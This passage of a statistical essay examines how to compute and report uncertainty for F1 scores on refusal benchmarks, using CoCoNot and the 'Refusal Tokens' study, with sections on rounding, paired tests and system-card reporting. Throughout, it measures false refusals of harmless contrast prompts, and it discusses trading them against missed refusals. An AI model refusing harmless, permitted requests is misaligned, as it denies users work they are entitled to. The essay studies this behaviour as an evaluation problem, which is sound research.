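The result is 0.0055, the same as for a bootstrap from the combined list, because this formula also lets the mix of prompts vary.

Goutte and Gaussier proposed a Bayesian method in 2005, and Idiap's *Source code for credible.bayesian.utils* (2023) implements it in a few lines. With a flat prior, the program draws U from a gamma distribution with shape TP + 1 and scale 2, and V from one with shape FP + FN + 2 and scale 1. U represents 2TP and V represents FP + FN, so U/(U + V) is a plausible value of F1. Thousands of draws give the uncertainty in F1, again about 0.0055.

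Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval, which had close to the right coverage even for small samples. They draw the shares of all four cells together, but for a benchmark with fixed class sizes, it makes more sense to draw the two rates separately, r from Beta(933, 69) and f from Beta(51, 330), and compute F1 from each pair. This gives an interval of about 0.929 to 0.950. With this many prompts, the choice of method changes the ends of the interval by no more than about 0.001.

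Researchers also use the delta-method interval from *Confidence interval for micro-averaged F1 and macro-averaged F1 scores* (Takahashi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2021). *Comparing supervised machine learning and large language models in title-abstract screening* uses this interval for F1, citing the correlation between precision and recall, and uses the bootstrap for every other measure. The bootstrap would also have accounted for the correlation, since it computes precision and recall from the same resampled data. In simulations with three classes, Takahashi and colleagues' nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 91% to 94% of the time with 100 items, and at least 94% of the time with 500.

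The "micro-averaged" F1 is calculated from the correct and incorrect labels of all classes together, so it equals accuracy, which is 0.914 for the count table. The "macro-averaged" F1 is the mean of the F1 for refusing (0.940) and the F1 for answering (0.848), or 0.894. An "F1" reported for a refusal benchmark could be any of these.

### Averaging runs or pooling their counts

After several runs, a researcher can average the F1 scores or add up the counts and compute one F1 from the totals. The two methods usually give different results for F1, but for accuracy they give the same result if the runs are the same size.

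*Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies* (Forman and Scholz, 2010) shows how large the difference can be. Forman and Scholz split a set of about 1,500 texts, 15 of them positive, into four parts and tested a separately trained classifier on each. The F1 scores were 100%, 89%, 38% and 50%, with a mean of 69%. Computing F1 from the average precision and recall gave 73%, and computing it from the pooled counts (14 true positives, 19 false positives and one false negative) gave 58%.

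Forman and Scholz simulated tests of a classifier with a known true F1 to see which figure to trust. Only the pooled score was nearly unbiased. The average of separate scores tended to be too low when positives were rare, because F1 is curved, so one missed positive in a small part lowers the score more than one extra hit raises it.

For repeated runs of a refusal benchmark, averaging the F1 scores gives nearly the same result as computing F1 from the pooled counts. Every run uses the same checkpoint and the same prompts, 1,000 of them positive, so the counts vary little. Suppose one run has 940 correct refusals and 45 false ones, and another has 924 and 55. Their F1 scores are 0.9471 and 0.9338, with a mean of 0.94045, and the pooled counts give 0.94046. The choice of method matters more for small subsets, such as a category with 20 prompts, where pooling is the safer default.

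### Different models with the same F1

A useless model can have a precise F1. A model that refuses everything would get an F1 of 0.841 in every run on CoCoNot, so the standard error from rerunning the benchmark would be zero.

Jain and colleagues' baseline without refusal training does much worse by this measure, with an F1 of 0.644. It refuses 1.3% of contrast prompts, which together with its F1 implies that it refuses about 48% of the prompts it should. It clearly distinguishes between the two classes, unlike a model that always refuses.

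*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves that a classifier with no information about its inputs gets its highest expected F1 by labeling everything positive. On CoCoNot, refusing each prompt with probability one half would give an F1 of about 0.59.

F1 can also stay almost the same while a model's behavior changes considerably. When Jain and colleagues applied the 0.1 threshold to the single refusal token, F1 went from 0.940 to 0.938. False refusals rose from 13.3% to 22.8%, and refusals of prompts the model should refuse rose from about 93.2% to 96.0%. (Jain and colleagues say that the false refusal rate doubled, but 22.8% is closer to double the 11.6% of their model with category tokens.)

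Each additional refusal adds 1 to the denominator of F1 and, if it is correct, 2 to the numerator. F1 therefore rises only if the chance that the refusal is correct exceeds F1/2, which is 0.47 here. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) derives the same rule for the best threshold. The lower threshold added about 28 correct refusals and 36 false ones. F1 fell slightly because only about 44% of these were correct, just under the 47% needed.

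Whether this is a good trade depends on the application. A developer worried about missed refusals might accept 36 false refusals for 28 correct ones, but the developer of a general assistant probably would not. Using F1 settles the question implicitly, because it weights the two errors almost equally.

| Model | Refuses prompts to refuse | Refuses contrast prompts | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
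| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% | 0.841 | 0.50 |
| No refusal training | 48% | 1.3% | 0.644 | 0.73 |
| Refusal token | 93.2% | 13.3% | 0.940 | 0.90 |
| Refusal token, threshold 0.1 | 96.0% | 22.8% | 0.938 | 0.87 |

Balanced accuracy, in the last column, is the average of r and 1 − f. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends it over F1 for evaluating judges, partly because a judge can have a high F1 despite poor performance on negatives. It doesn't depend on the class sizes, and it gives 0.50 to any model whose refusals don't depend on the prompt. It is less precise than F1, though. In the running case its standard error is 0.0096, nearly twice that of F1, because half of its weight falls on only 379 prompts. It also still combines the two error rates into a single number, weighting them equally.

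The two refusal rates show the change in behavior directly. False refusals rose by 9.5 points, which is large compared with the standard errors of the two rates, 1.7 and 2.2 points. F1 fell by 0.002, which is less than the generation noise of one run.

### Changing the mix of prompts

Dividing the formula for F1 by P leaves only the two rates and the ratio of contrast prompts to prompts to refuse, m = N/P:

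F1 = 2r / (r + 1 + mf)

One can put any ratio into this formula without running the model again. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) calls the result "calibrated F1". The table uses the rates from the count table and from the lower threshold:

| Contrast prompts per 1,000 prompts to refuse | Refusal token | Threshold 0.1 | Refuses everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 0.952 | 0.957 | 0.909 |
| 379 (CoCoNot) | 0.940 | 0.938 | 0.841 |
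| 1,000 | 0.903 | 0.878 | 0.667 |
| 4,750 (mix of Mishra and colleagues) | 0.729 | 0.632 | 0.296 |
| 99,000 | 0.124 | 0.079 | 0.020 |

The model that scores 0.940 on CoCoNot would score 0.903 with equal class sizes, although its behavior is the same in every row. The last row corresponds to a service where one request in 100 should be refused. Actual F1 on such a service would probably be higher, because most ordinary requests are easier to recognize as harmless than contrast prompts are.

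The mix of prompts also affects the order of the models. With fewer than about 330 contrast prompts per 1,000 prompts to refuse, the lower threshold has the higher F1. CoCoNot's 379 is not far above that point, so a slightly different benchmark design would have reversed the ranking. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020) describe such reversals in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* and warn that researchers could pick a mix that favors their own method. They suggest plotting F1 against the mix instead of reporting one value.

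Recomputing F1 for a different mix of classes also changes its standard error. At equal class sizes, the slope for f becomes −0.438, and the standard error rises from 0.0053 to 0.0087 on the same data because the formula gives more weight to the small set of contrast prompts.

For this reason, Brabec and colleagues advise choosing class sizes that give both rates small errors, then calculating the score for whatever mix is of interest, rather than building a test set to match the mix expected in use. CoCoNot would need about 1,800 contrast prompts to estimate f as precisely as r. Readers can do this calculation themselves if a paper prints both rates and both class sizes, but not from F1 alone, because many different pairs of rates can give the same F1.

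## How many decimal places a standard error justifies

Jain and colleagues give the F1 of their model with the refusal token as 0.940, not 0.94, and they defend the third decimal with the standard error of less than 0.002. Their argument seems to be this:

1. They generated and graded responses more than once.
2. The standard error they measured in this way is below 0.002.
3. A digit is informative if the standard error is not much larger than one unit of that digit.
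4. One unit of the third decimal is 0.001, so F1 scores should have three decimals.

The conclusion is right, but it would still be right if the standard error were several times larger, so reporting a score to three decimal places is weak evidence that the score is precise.

### What the 0.002 could refer to

Jain and colleagues don't give the number of runs or a formula. The error budget suggests that 0.002 applies to a mean of at least four runs, but this is only an inference.

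It is also unclear which models the limit covers, and a limit that holds for one model in the study may not hold for another. The model without the refusal token responded less consistently. Applying the delta method to its refusal rates and its within-prompt variance of 0.048 gives a standard deviation of 0.0043 for a single run, so it takes five runs to bring the standard error below 0.002. For the baseline without refusal training, one more percentage point of correct refusals raises F1 by 0.009, compared with 0.005 for the model with the token. Even if the baseline responded as consistently as the model with the token, a single run would have a standard deviation of about 0.005.

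Two of the published scores may show the noise directly. The model with a separate refusal token for each category has an F1 of 0.935 in the main results. An appendix on thresholds gives 0.938 for what appears to be the same model before any threshold is applied. If these are two runs of one checkpoint, the difference of 0.003 would be unremarkable whether the standard deviation of a run is 0.002 or 0.0035.

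### What rounding costs

Rounding to a step of size h adds an error between −h/2 and h/2. If every value in that range is equally likely, the error has a standard deviation of h/√12. That is 0.0029 for two decimals and 0.0003 for three. Rounding error is roughly independent of the noise in the score, so the variances add:

error of the printed score = √(SE² + h²/12)

| Source of the standard error | Before rounding | Three decimals | Two decimals |
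| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean of five runs, same prompts | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 0.0033 |
| Limit in *Refusal Tokens* | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0.0035 |
| One run, same prompts | 0.0035 | 0.0035 | 0.0045 |
| One run, new prompts | 0.0053 | 0.0053 | 0.0060 |

If the standard error is 0.002, rounding to two decimals adds more error than the measurement already had. The mean of five runs, rounded to two decimals, is about as imprecise as a single run reported to three, so rounding loses the precision gained from the other four runs. Even with a standard error of 0.0053, three decimals are better, because dropping the third would increase the error by 14%.

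Rounding to a step as large as the standard error generally increases the error by 4%, and a step twice as large increases it by 15%. The third decimal of an F1 score can therefore be dropped once the standard error reaches about 0.01. Jain and colleagues didn't need a standard error as low as 0.002 to justify reporting a third decimal.

The formula fails when the noise is much smaller than the rounding step. If every run of a checkpoint scores between 0.944 and 0.945, each score rounds to 0.94. The rounding error is then nearly the same in every run, so averaging the rounded scores doesn't remove it.

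A digit can be worth printing even if it rarely repeats from run to run. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.0035 across runs, two runs of the same checkpoint on the same prompts would agree to three decimals only about 8% of the time. The third decimal still improves the estimate slightly, but it can't be used to rank two models whose scores differ only in that digit.

### How much one label changes a score

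F1 can take only certain values on a finite benchmark. In the running case, changing one label moves F1 by about 0.0005, so a difference of 0.001 corresponds to about two of the 1,379 labels. A fourth decimal would distinguish scores that differ by a single label, which is more detail than anyone needs to judge the model.

Extra digits do help readers who want to reconstruct the counts. With 50 false refusals, the published 0.940 is consistent with only two counts of correct refusals, while 0.94 would be consistent with 19, from 922 to 940.

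The steps are much larger for single categories. One label changes the refusal rate by 0.0025 in the safety category, which has an inferred 395 prompts, and by 0.012 in the smallest category, which has 82. If the model refuses 72 of those 82 prompts, its rate is 0.878, and the next rate a single run can produce is 0.890.

The third decimal of a category rate can still be useful. If the smallest category's published rate of 0.852 had been rounded to 0.85, it would have been consistent with 70 refusals out of 82, and the missing label would have gone unnoticed. Researchers could publish the counts so that readers don't have to infer them from the rates.

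Tables should also keep trailing zeros. Jain and colleagues report an F1 of 0.92 for a Llama 3.1 model without the refusal token and 0.944 for the version with it. If 0.92 was rounded to two decimals, the true gap could be anywhere from about 0.019 to 0.029. The refusal rates in the same row, weighted by the inferred category sizes, give an F1 of 0.920, so the table probably omits a trailing zero.

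### Rounding rules from metrology

In metrology, the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM) advises that two significant digits are usually enough for an uncertainty and that the result should be rounded to the same decimal place. It allows more digits where they prevent rounding errors in later calculations.

The Particle Data Group, which compiles measurements in particle physics, uses a more specific rule. It looks at the first three significant digits of the error:

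- From 100 to 354, it keeps two digits.
- From 355 to 949, it keeps one digit.
- From 950 to 999, it rounds up to 1,000 and keeps two digits.

It then gives the measured value to the same decimal place as the error. The table applies this rule to the running case, using the unrounded F1 of 0.9405 from the count table.

| Score | Standard error | Rounded result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F1, new prompts, one run | 0.0053 | 0.940 ± 0.005 |
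| F1, limit in *Refusal Tokens* | 0.0020 | 0.9405 ± 0.0020 |
| F1 of the baseline without refusal training, new prompts | 0.0145 | 0.644 ± 0.014 |
| False refusal rate, new prompts | 0.0174 | 0.133 ± 0.017 |
| Refusal rate in the smallest category, new prompts | 0.0361 | 0.88 ± 0.04 |

Under the rule, a score with a standard error of 0.0020 gets four decimals, and one with a standard error between about 0.0036 and 0.035 gets three. Three decimals are therefore the normal choice for a benchmark of CoCoNot's size if the standard error includes prompt noise. Of the scores in the table, only the rate for the smallest category should have two.

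The rule keeps more digits than are needed to limit rounding error, since it holds the added error below half a percent. Physicists can keep those digits because they print the error beside the value. Many readers learned a different convention at school, in which the last digit of a number is uncertain by about one unit, so a 0.940 printed without its error looks accurate to about 0.001.

### Do extra digits mislead readers?

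The main objection to a third decimal is that people will use it to rank models. Jain and colleagues do something similar. Adding the refusal token to Mistral v0.3 raised F1 from 0.936 to 0.939. They call the gain mild but still include Mistral when they report benefits in all the models they explored. The gap of 0.003 is smaller than the likely standard deviation of a single run. With two decimals, both scores would have been 0.94, with no gain to report.

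However, rounding hides small gaps only when both scores fall on the same side of a rounding boundary. Jain and colleagues also report an F1 of 0.944 for Llama 3.1 with the refusal token and 0.946 for a Llama-3 model with category thresholds. Rounding these to two decimals would give 0.94 and 0.95, increasing the gap from 0.002 to 0.01.

Printing an interval answers the objection better, because it shows readers how much of a gap could be noise. An interval matters even more for numbers calculated from the scores. Jain and colleagues describe the rise in F1 from 0.918 to 0.940 as a 26.8% (0.022/0.082) decrease in the error rate. Rounding alone means the true figure could be anywhere from 25.8% to 27.9%. If each score also has an independent standard error of 0.002, the percentage has a standard error of 3 percentage points. The Particle Data Group's rule would permit "26.8 ± 3.0", but a reader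 who sees only "26.8%" will probably assume much less uncertainty.

Even when a table reports intervals, its layout can encourage people to rank scores that differ only by noise. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one table gives the share of harmful requests to which each model responded harmlessly. On Claude.ai, the older Claude Fable 5 scored 99.54% (± 0.07%) and Fable 5.1 scored 99.53% (± 0.08%). Anthropic set the first score in bold as the best and underlined the second as the runner-up, although the difference is a small fraction of either error. Rounding to one decimal would have produced a tie. Alternatively, a table could keep both decimals and mark every score that the data can't distinguish from the best.

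### How developers report refusal scores

Anthropic's harmless response rate is close to a refusal rate, but it also includes responses that safely redirect the user. The September 2026 system card gives most single-turn results as percentages with two decimal places and an error value. The captions don't define the error or give the numbers of prompts and runs.

On Claude.ai, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.98% (± 0.05%) of harmful requests about child safety, so its failure rate was about 0.02%. An error of 0.05 points is too large to be one standard error of that rate. If responses are independent, the standard error is about equal to the failure rate when there is one failure, and smaller than the rate when there are more. The error does fit the half-width of a 95% interval for one failure in just over 4,000 responses.

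Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% (± 0.73%) on the full set of harmful requests and Claude Opus 5 scored 96.34% (± 0.16%). If both errors are half-widths of 95% confidence intervals and the responses are independent, the errors correspond to about 3,600 responses from Fable 5.1 and 53,000 from Opus 5. Anthropic may have collected far fewer responses from Fable 5.1, or it may have calculated the two errors differently. The number of responses and a definition of the error would settle the question.

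The errors also have the usual problems near 0% and 100%. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1's harmless rate for child safety was 99.90% (± 0.15%), so the interval extends past 100%. Scores of exactly 0% or 100% have no error. For the longer conversations about child safety, Anthropic reports whole percentages, such as 84% (± 6%), which suits the larger errors.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is clearer about some of its results. Its table of refusal rates for a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusal training) includes labeled 95% confidence intervals. For requests that combine text and images, OpenAI notes that a decline in one category is not statistically significant. Other results are given without a standard error or confidence interval. In tests of whether a user can override higher-priority instructions, Astra's robustness was 99.99%. If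 that is a share of attempts, at least one failed, and there must have been at least 6,667 attempts for the score to round to 99.99%. A reader can't tell the actual number of attempts or how similar they were.

In a separate announcement, OpenAI writes that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The first figure has one decimal place and the second has none, which hardly matters with a gap of more than 30 points but would matter if the scores were close.

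Scores from different system cards may not be comparable, because the benchmark may have changed. Anthropic warns that its results for older models differ from those in earlier cards because of routine updates to the evaluations. OpenAI gives a similar warning about changes to its policies, graders and datasets. A standard error computed from one version of a test doesn't account for such changes, so a report should give the version of the benchmark and the judge with each score.

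### Official advice

Official guidance focuses more on errors and intervals than on digits. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose members include the United Kingdom and the United States, published *Best Practice* in July 2026. It tells evaluators to report results with standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals (the Bayesian equivalent). It also tells them to run several trials per item, report the number, and state how they combined the trials into a score. Finally, it asks them to record the model version, provider and all relevant settings, and to check the judge against human labels on a representative sample.

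The guidance is mainly about tests of what models can do and explicitly excludes refusal testing, but these recommendations don't depend on what the benchmark measures. The sentence in *Refusal Tokens* falls short of them because it gives a limit on the standard error but omits the number of trials and how they were combined.

In *New Report*, an announcement of its publication AI 800-3, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results can rely on implicit assumptions, mix up different notions of performance, or misstate the uncertainty. The publication uses generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each item and split the variance of the scores into its sources. NIST tested this approach on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks and found that it quantified uncertainty more efficiently than existing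 methods that don't use regression. A research group without time to fit such a model can still follow its basic logic by saying whether a standard error applies to the prompts in the file or to new ones.

Some developers have given the same advice. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) recommends reporting a standard error beside every score, calculated by grouping related questions where necessary. Anthropic's 2026 system card doesn't label its errors in those terms, so readers have to infer what they are. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, describes adoption of such methods as uneven.

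### Standard errors and 95% intervals as error bars

An error bar on a chart can show one standard error to either side of the score or a 95% interval, which is about twice as wide. In the running case, the bar for a claim about new prompts would run from 0.935 to 0.946 if it showed one standard error, and from 0.930 to 0.951 if it showed a 95% interval. Readers can't tell which it shows unless the chart is labeled.

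Arawjo argues for the wider bar in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*. A bar of one standard error to either side has only about a 68% chance of containing the true value, but people tend to treat it as nearly certain to contain it. Arawjo found that AI developers who draw error bars usually draw standard errors and often don't label them. In one example, the label on a set of Anthropic results includes "bootstrap sampling within problems" but not what the bars show.

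The 95% interval can mislead in the other direction, because two scores can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. For two independent scores with equal standard errors, intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006, well below the usual 0.05 threshold. If bars of one standard error just touch, the p-value is about 0.16. Neither kind of bar replaces a test of the difference itself, particularly when both models answered the same prompts.

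An error bar with sharp ends also encourages people to treat values just inside it as plausible and values just outside it as impossible. Arawjo proposes a bar that is solid across the 95% interval and then fades, to 20% opacity at the ends of the 99% interval and 2% at the ends of the 99.9% interval. The idea draws on experiments by Correll and Gleicher, published in 2014, in which people drew more accurate conclusions from gradient plots than from bar charts with error bars.

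In a table or a sentence, a 95% interval is the safer default for readers, while the standard error is more convenient for anyone who wants to do further calculations. A paper has room for both. What matters most is to state which parts of the measurement the error covers. For the model with the refusal token, using the estimates for the running case, a complete reporting line could be:

> The checkpoint's F1 for refusing is 0.940, with a standard error of 0.005 and a 95% interval of 0.930 to 0.951. The standard error and interval cover the choice of prompts, variation in the model's responses and inconsistent grading, but not judge bias or training-seed noise. In one run on CoCoNot, judged by Llama 3.1 70B, the checkpoint refused 93.2% of the 1,000 prompts it should refuse and 13.3% of the 379 contrast prompts. The estimated standard deviation between runs on the same prompts, including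 grading, is 0.0035.

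## Testing the difference between two finetuned models

Jain and colleagues' model without the refusal token has an F1 of 0.918, and their model with the token has 0.940. Whether the token helps in general is a question about training recipes. To answer the narrower question of whether these two checkpoints differ by more than measurement error, we need the standard error of the difference between their F1 scores.

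### Separate and paired measurements

If each model responds to its own sample of prompts, the errors in the two scores are independent and their variances add up:

SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²)

The z statistic is the gap divided by its standard error. If the models don't truly differ, z falls outside ±1.96 only 5% of the time. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, if there is no true difference.

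Usually, both models respond to the same prompts. A benchmark that happens to contain many difficult prompts then lowers both scores, and much of this shared bad luck cancels in the difference. Miller gives the standard error for a paired comparison, which compares the two models prompt by prompt:

SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2ρ × SE(A) × SE(B))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two models' scores across prompts. If ρ is 0, pairing does not reduce the standard error. If ρ is 0.5 and the models have equal standard errors, the paired standard error is 71% of the unpaired one.

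The results of similar systems tend to be highly correlated. Yeh (2000), in *More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences*, measured this correlation for programs that find grammatical relations in sentences. Nine of ten correlations were between 0.29 and 0.53 for pairs of different methods trained on the same data, and 37 of 40 were at least 0.5 for variants of a single method. Two models finetuned from the same base model on nearly the same data are more like the variants.

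The table shows how pairing works for the models with and without the token. The published rates determine how many prompts each model refuses, but the split between the columns is invented, because Jain and colleagues don't publish labels for individual prompts.

| | Both refuse | Only the model without the token refuses | Only the model with the token refuses | Both answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
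| 1,000 prompts to refuse | 882 | 25 | 50 | 43 |
| 379 contrast prompts | 35 | 34 | 15 | 295 |

The model without the token refuses 69 contrast prompts and the model with it refuses 50. The gap of 19 comes entirely from the 49 prompts on which the models disagree. Treated as separate measurements, the two false refusal rates differ by 5.0 percentage points with a standard error of 2.6, so z is 1.9. For paired data, the standard error is

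√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

where b and c are the two kinds of disagreement. This gives 1.8 points and a z of 2.7. The same two rates now differ significantly.

### McNemar's test for refusal rates

McNemar's test, published in 1947, uses only the disagreements. If both models were equally likely to refuse, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, so b and c should be about equal. The test statistic is

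z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

The test statistic is 19/√49 = 2.71 (p = 0.007) for the contrast prompts in the table and 25/√75 = 2.89 (p = 0.004) for the prompts the models should refuse.

The published rates determine only b − c. If the two models' false refusals were independent, the models would disagree on about 101 contrast prompts and z would be 1.9. If the model without the token refused every contrast prompt that the model with the token refuses, they would disagree on only 19 and z would be 4.4. Readers can't tell where z falls between these values without the labels for each prompt.

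The normal approximation becomes doubtful when there are few disagreements. The exact version of the test computes the probability of such an uneven split from the binomial distribution, but it is too cautious. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, checked several versions in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no true difference. At a nominal 5%, the exact test's false alarm rate was below 4% in every scenario. The normal approximation's rate sometimes exceeded 5% but never exceeded 5.4%.

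They recommend either the normal approximation or the mid-p version, whose false-positive rate never exceeded 5%. The mid-p version subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value. For the 34 to 15 split, the exact p-value is 0.009 and the mid-p value is 0.007. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found the same pattern in simulations with 500 prompts, where the exact test detected real differences about three percentage points less often.

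A large benchmark can still have too few disagreements to reveal a real difference. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing language models for unfair treatment, applies the exact test to pairs of matched prompts given to one model. With nine disagreements, the test reaches 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference) only if the true share going one way is at least 91%. If the true split is 75:25, the same power requires about 30 disagreements.

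Weidener and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on 703 pairs of responses and found six disagreements. The exact test would be significant only if all six went the same way (p = 0.03), since a five-to-one split gives p = 0.22. Even six in the same direction would be weaker evidence than it seems if several came from repeated responses to one prompt. When each prompt has several responses, it is better to average each model's labels per prompt and then apply the paired standard error to the differences between the averages.

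### Paired tests for F1

McNemar's test doesn't work for F1, because a single prompt has no F1 score. *Appendix - Recommended Statistical Significance Tests for NLP Tasks* (2018) recommends a bootstrap or permutation test for F-scores, using the paired version if both systems processed the same data.

The paired bootstrap repeatedly resamples prompts within each class, as for a single model's F1, but scores both models on the same resample and records the difference in F1. If the middle 95% of these differences excludes zero, the difference between the models is significant at the 5% level. Drawing prompts separately for each model would ignore the correlation between their results on the same prompts.

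For the invented table, the delta method gives a paired standard error of 0.0057 for the F1 gap, and the bootstrap should give almost the same value. The interval for the gap is about 0.011 to 0.034. Treating the scores as independent gives a standard error of 0.0081 and an interval of 0.007 to 0.038.

A permutation test assumes that the two models are interchangeable, so swapping their labels on any prompt would not change the expected result. For each prompt on which the models disagree, the test swaps the two labels with probability one half, then recomputes the F1 gap over the whole benchmark. It repeats this shuffle many times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a gap at least as large as the real one.

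The choice of test can change the conclusion. Yeh compared two methods whose precisions were 49% and 64%. A chi-squared test, which assumes independent results, gave a p-value between 0.1 and 0.2, while a permutation test gave one below 0.04.

### How much pairing and averaging help in practice

Wang measured paired noise for more than 100,000 pairs of models on many tests. The total variance of the paired difference was usually close to the variance of one model's own score, which gives a simple rule of thumb:

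SE(A − B) ≈ SE(A)

For two models with similar scores, an unpaired comparison has a standard error √2 times as large as a paired one, so it needs twice as many prompts for the same precision. Kotawala's results agree well with this. Across 40 comparisons of open models, the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many prompts as the paired one.

Wang explains the rule with a simple model. Each question has a probability u that either of two similar models gets it right, and u follows a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, where p is the average score, so most questions have u near 0 or 1. Each model's generation noise then has a variance of p(1 − p)/2 per question. The combined variance for the two models is p(1 − p), the same as the total variance of a single score.

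This statistical model assumes that each question is equally hard for both language models, so the choice of questions adds no noise to the difference. In practice, difficulty differs somewhat between language models, but Wang found that noise from generation usually exceeded noise from the choice of questions in paired comparisons at temperatures between 0.7 and 1. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half that from generation.

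Averaging several responses per question reduces generation noise, so it can help a paired comparison much more than it helps a single score. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, Wang estimates that two models with about 50% accuracy must differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired comparison. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and combining pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4.

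Wang used 500 software tasks to compare two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. The paired comparison had a z of 1.7 with one response per task. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints of each run raised z to 3.5.

All of Wang's data come from tests of whether answers are correct, so the findings may not apply to refusals. The available figures are mixed. For Jain and colleagues' models, the Beta model predicts a within-prompt variance of 0.039 with the token and 0.052 without it. The estimates from repeated responses were 0.033 and 0.048, so the Beta model fits fairly well if the agreement rates belong to these checkpoints.

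The rule of thumb doesn't hold for the two Claude models. Opus 4.5 refused in 32.9% of its responses to harmless prompts, which implies a variance of 0.22 per response. Even if all six disagreements with Opus 4.6 were on these prompts, the paired variance would be only about 0.026. The rule would therefore overstate the standard error of the difference by a factor of about three or more.

Refusals could also break the rule in the other direction. If finetuning makes one model refuse a whole category of prompts that another model answers, the models will disagree on those prompts in every run. The choice of prompts then matters more than generation noise, and averaging repeated responses helps little. The high agreement between repeated responses in Larsen's tests also suggests that refusal benchmarks may have less generation noise to remove than a difficult mathematics test.

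### The gaps in *Refusal Tokens*

The table gives z for three gaps under three assumptions about the error. The first column applies the limit of 0.002 that Jain and colleagues report to each score, so the gap has a standard error of 0.0028. The second uses the estimated generation and grading noise of single runs, which is 0.0043 for the model without the token and 0.0035 for the others, though the figure for the model with category tokens is a guess based on the model with one token. The last column includes prompt noise and treats the scores as unpaired, with standard errors between 0.0050 and 0.0061.

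| Comparison | F1 scores | z, 0.002 per score | z, single runs, same prompts | z, total error, unpaired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No token and one refusal token | 0.918 and 0.940 | 7.8 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Category tokens and one refusal token | 0.935 and 0.940 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.65 |
| Category tokens, without and with thresholds | 0.935 and 0.946 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 1.5 |

A paired test needs the unpublished labels for each prompt, but the last two columns give a rough range for its result. Pairing can remove prompt noise but not generation noise, so z can't be much higher than in the single-run column. If prompts that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, z also won't be lower than in the last column. Wang's rule of thumb would give about 3.8, 0.9 and 2.1 for the three values.

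The gap between 0.918 and 0.940 is therefore significant under every assumption. The gap between 0.935 and 0.940 is not significant under any of them, so the data don't show whether one refusal token or a token per category gives the higher F1. For the gap between 0.935 and 0.946, the conclusion depends on how strongly the two sets of responses are correlated.

In *evalci*, a software library for statistical tests, Chandrahas (2026) compared nine models' scores on the knowledge test MMLU. Here too, only the totals were public, so he used an unpaired test, which he describes as conservative. Even with 14,042 questions, three of the eight gaps between models next to each other in the ranking were not significant.

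Chandrahas also corrected for the 36 possible comparisons among nine models, because with enough tests some gaps will look significant by chance. The simplest correction multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. The gap between 0.918 and 0.940 has an unpaired p-value of 0.007, or 0.02 after correcting for the three comparisons in the table, so it remains significant.

None of these tests accounts for judge errors that differ between the models. If a judge makes the same errors for both models, much of the bias cancels in the difference. In a pilot for *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), replacing the judge raised the overall rate of unsafe answers from 6.4% to 17.4%, but the difference between two prompt conditions fell only from 11.5 to 9.9 points. That comparison used only one model, though, and finetuning a model can change how accurately a judge labels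 its answers.

### An interval for the 26.8% decrease

The 26.8% decrease in the error rate that Jain and colleagues report is the fall in 1 − F1 from 0.082 to 0.060. The number of wrong responses falls by a similar share, from 162 to 118.

For a ratio like 0.060/0.082, it is best to compute the interval on a logarithmic scale, where the standard error is approximately

√((SE(A)/0.060)² + (SE(B)/0.082)²)

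with A as the model with the token. If each score has a standard error of 0.002, the 95% interval for the decrease is 21% to 33%. With the single-run noise from the table, it is 15% to 37%, and with unpaired total error it is 8% to 42%. The token model almost certainly makes fewer errors on prompts of this kind, as this judge labels them, but "about a quarter fewer" would describe the result better than 26.8%.

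### Thresholds chosen on the test prompts

Another problem, which the standard error doesn't cover, is that Jain and colleagues chose the thresholds behind the 0.946 score on the same CoCoNot evaluation prompts they used to compute it. The score comes from the model with category tokens, after they made it refuse more readily in two categories: requests that treat the model as a person, and questions with no settled answer. They tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 for each of the two tokens and kept the values with the highest F1.

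Picking the best of several noisy scores favors settings that scored well by chance on the prompts used. If nine thresholds had the same true F1 and their scores had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.002, the highest score would be 0.003 too high on average. Scores for neighboring thresholds share most of their errors, which makes the bias smaller.

Two details suggest that the bias is modest here. First, to save time, Jain and colleagues chose the thresholds by checking only the first token the model produced, then generated and judged new, full responses for the final score. Lucky responses during selection therefore could not raise that score, though the choice of prompts could still favor the selected thresholds. Second, the best threshold for both tokens was 0.1, the lowest they tried. This looks more like a steady trend toward better scores at lower thresholds than a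 lucky peak among nine similar values.

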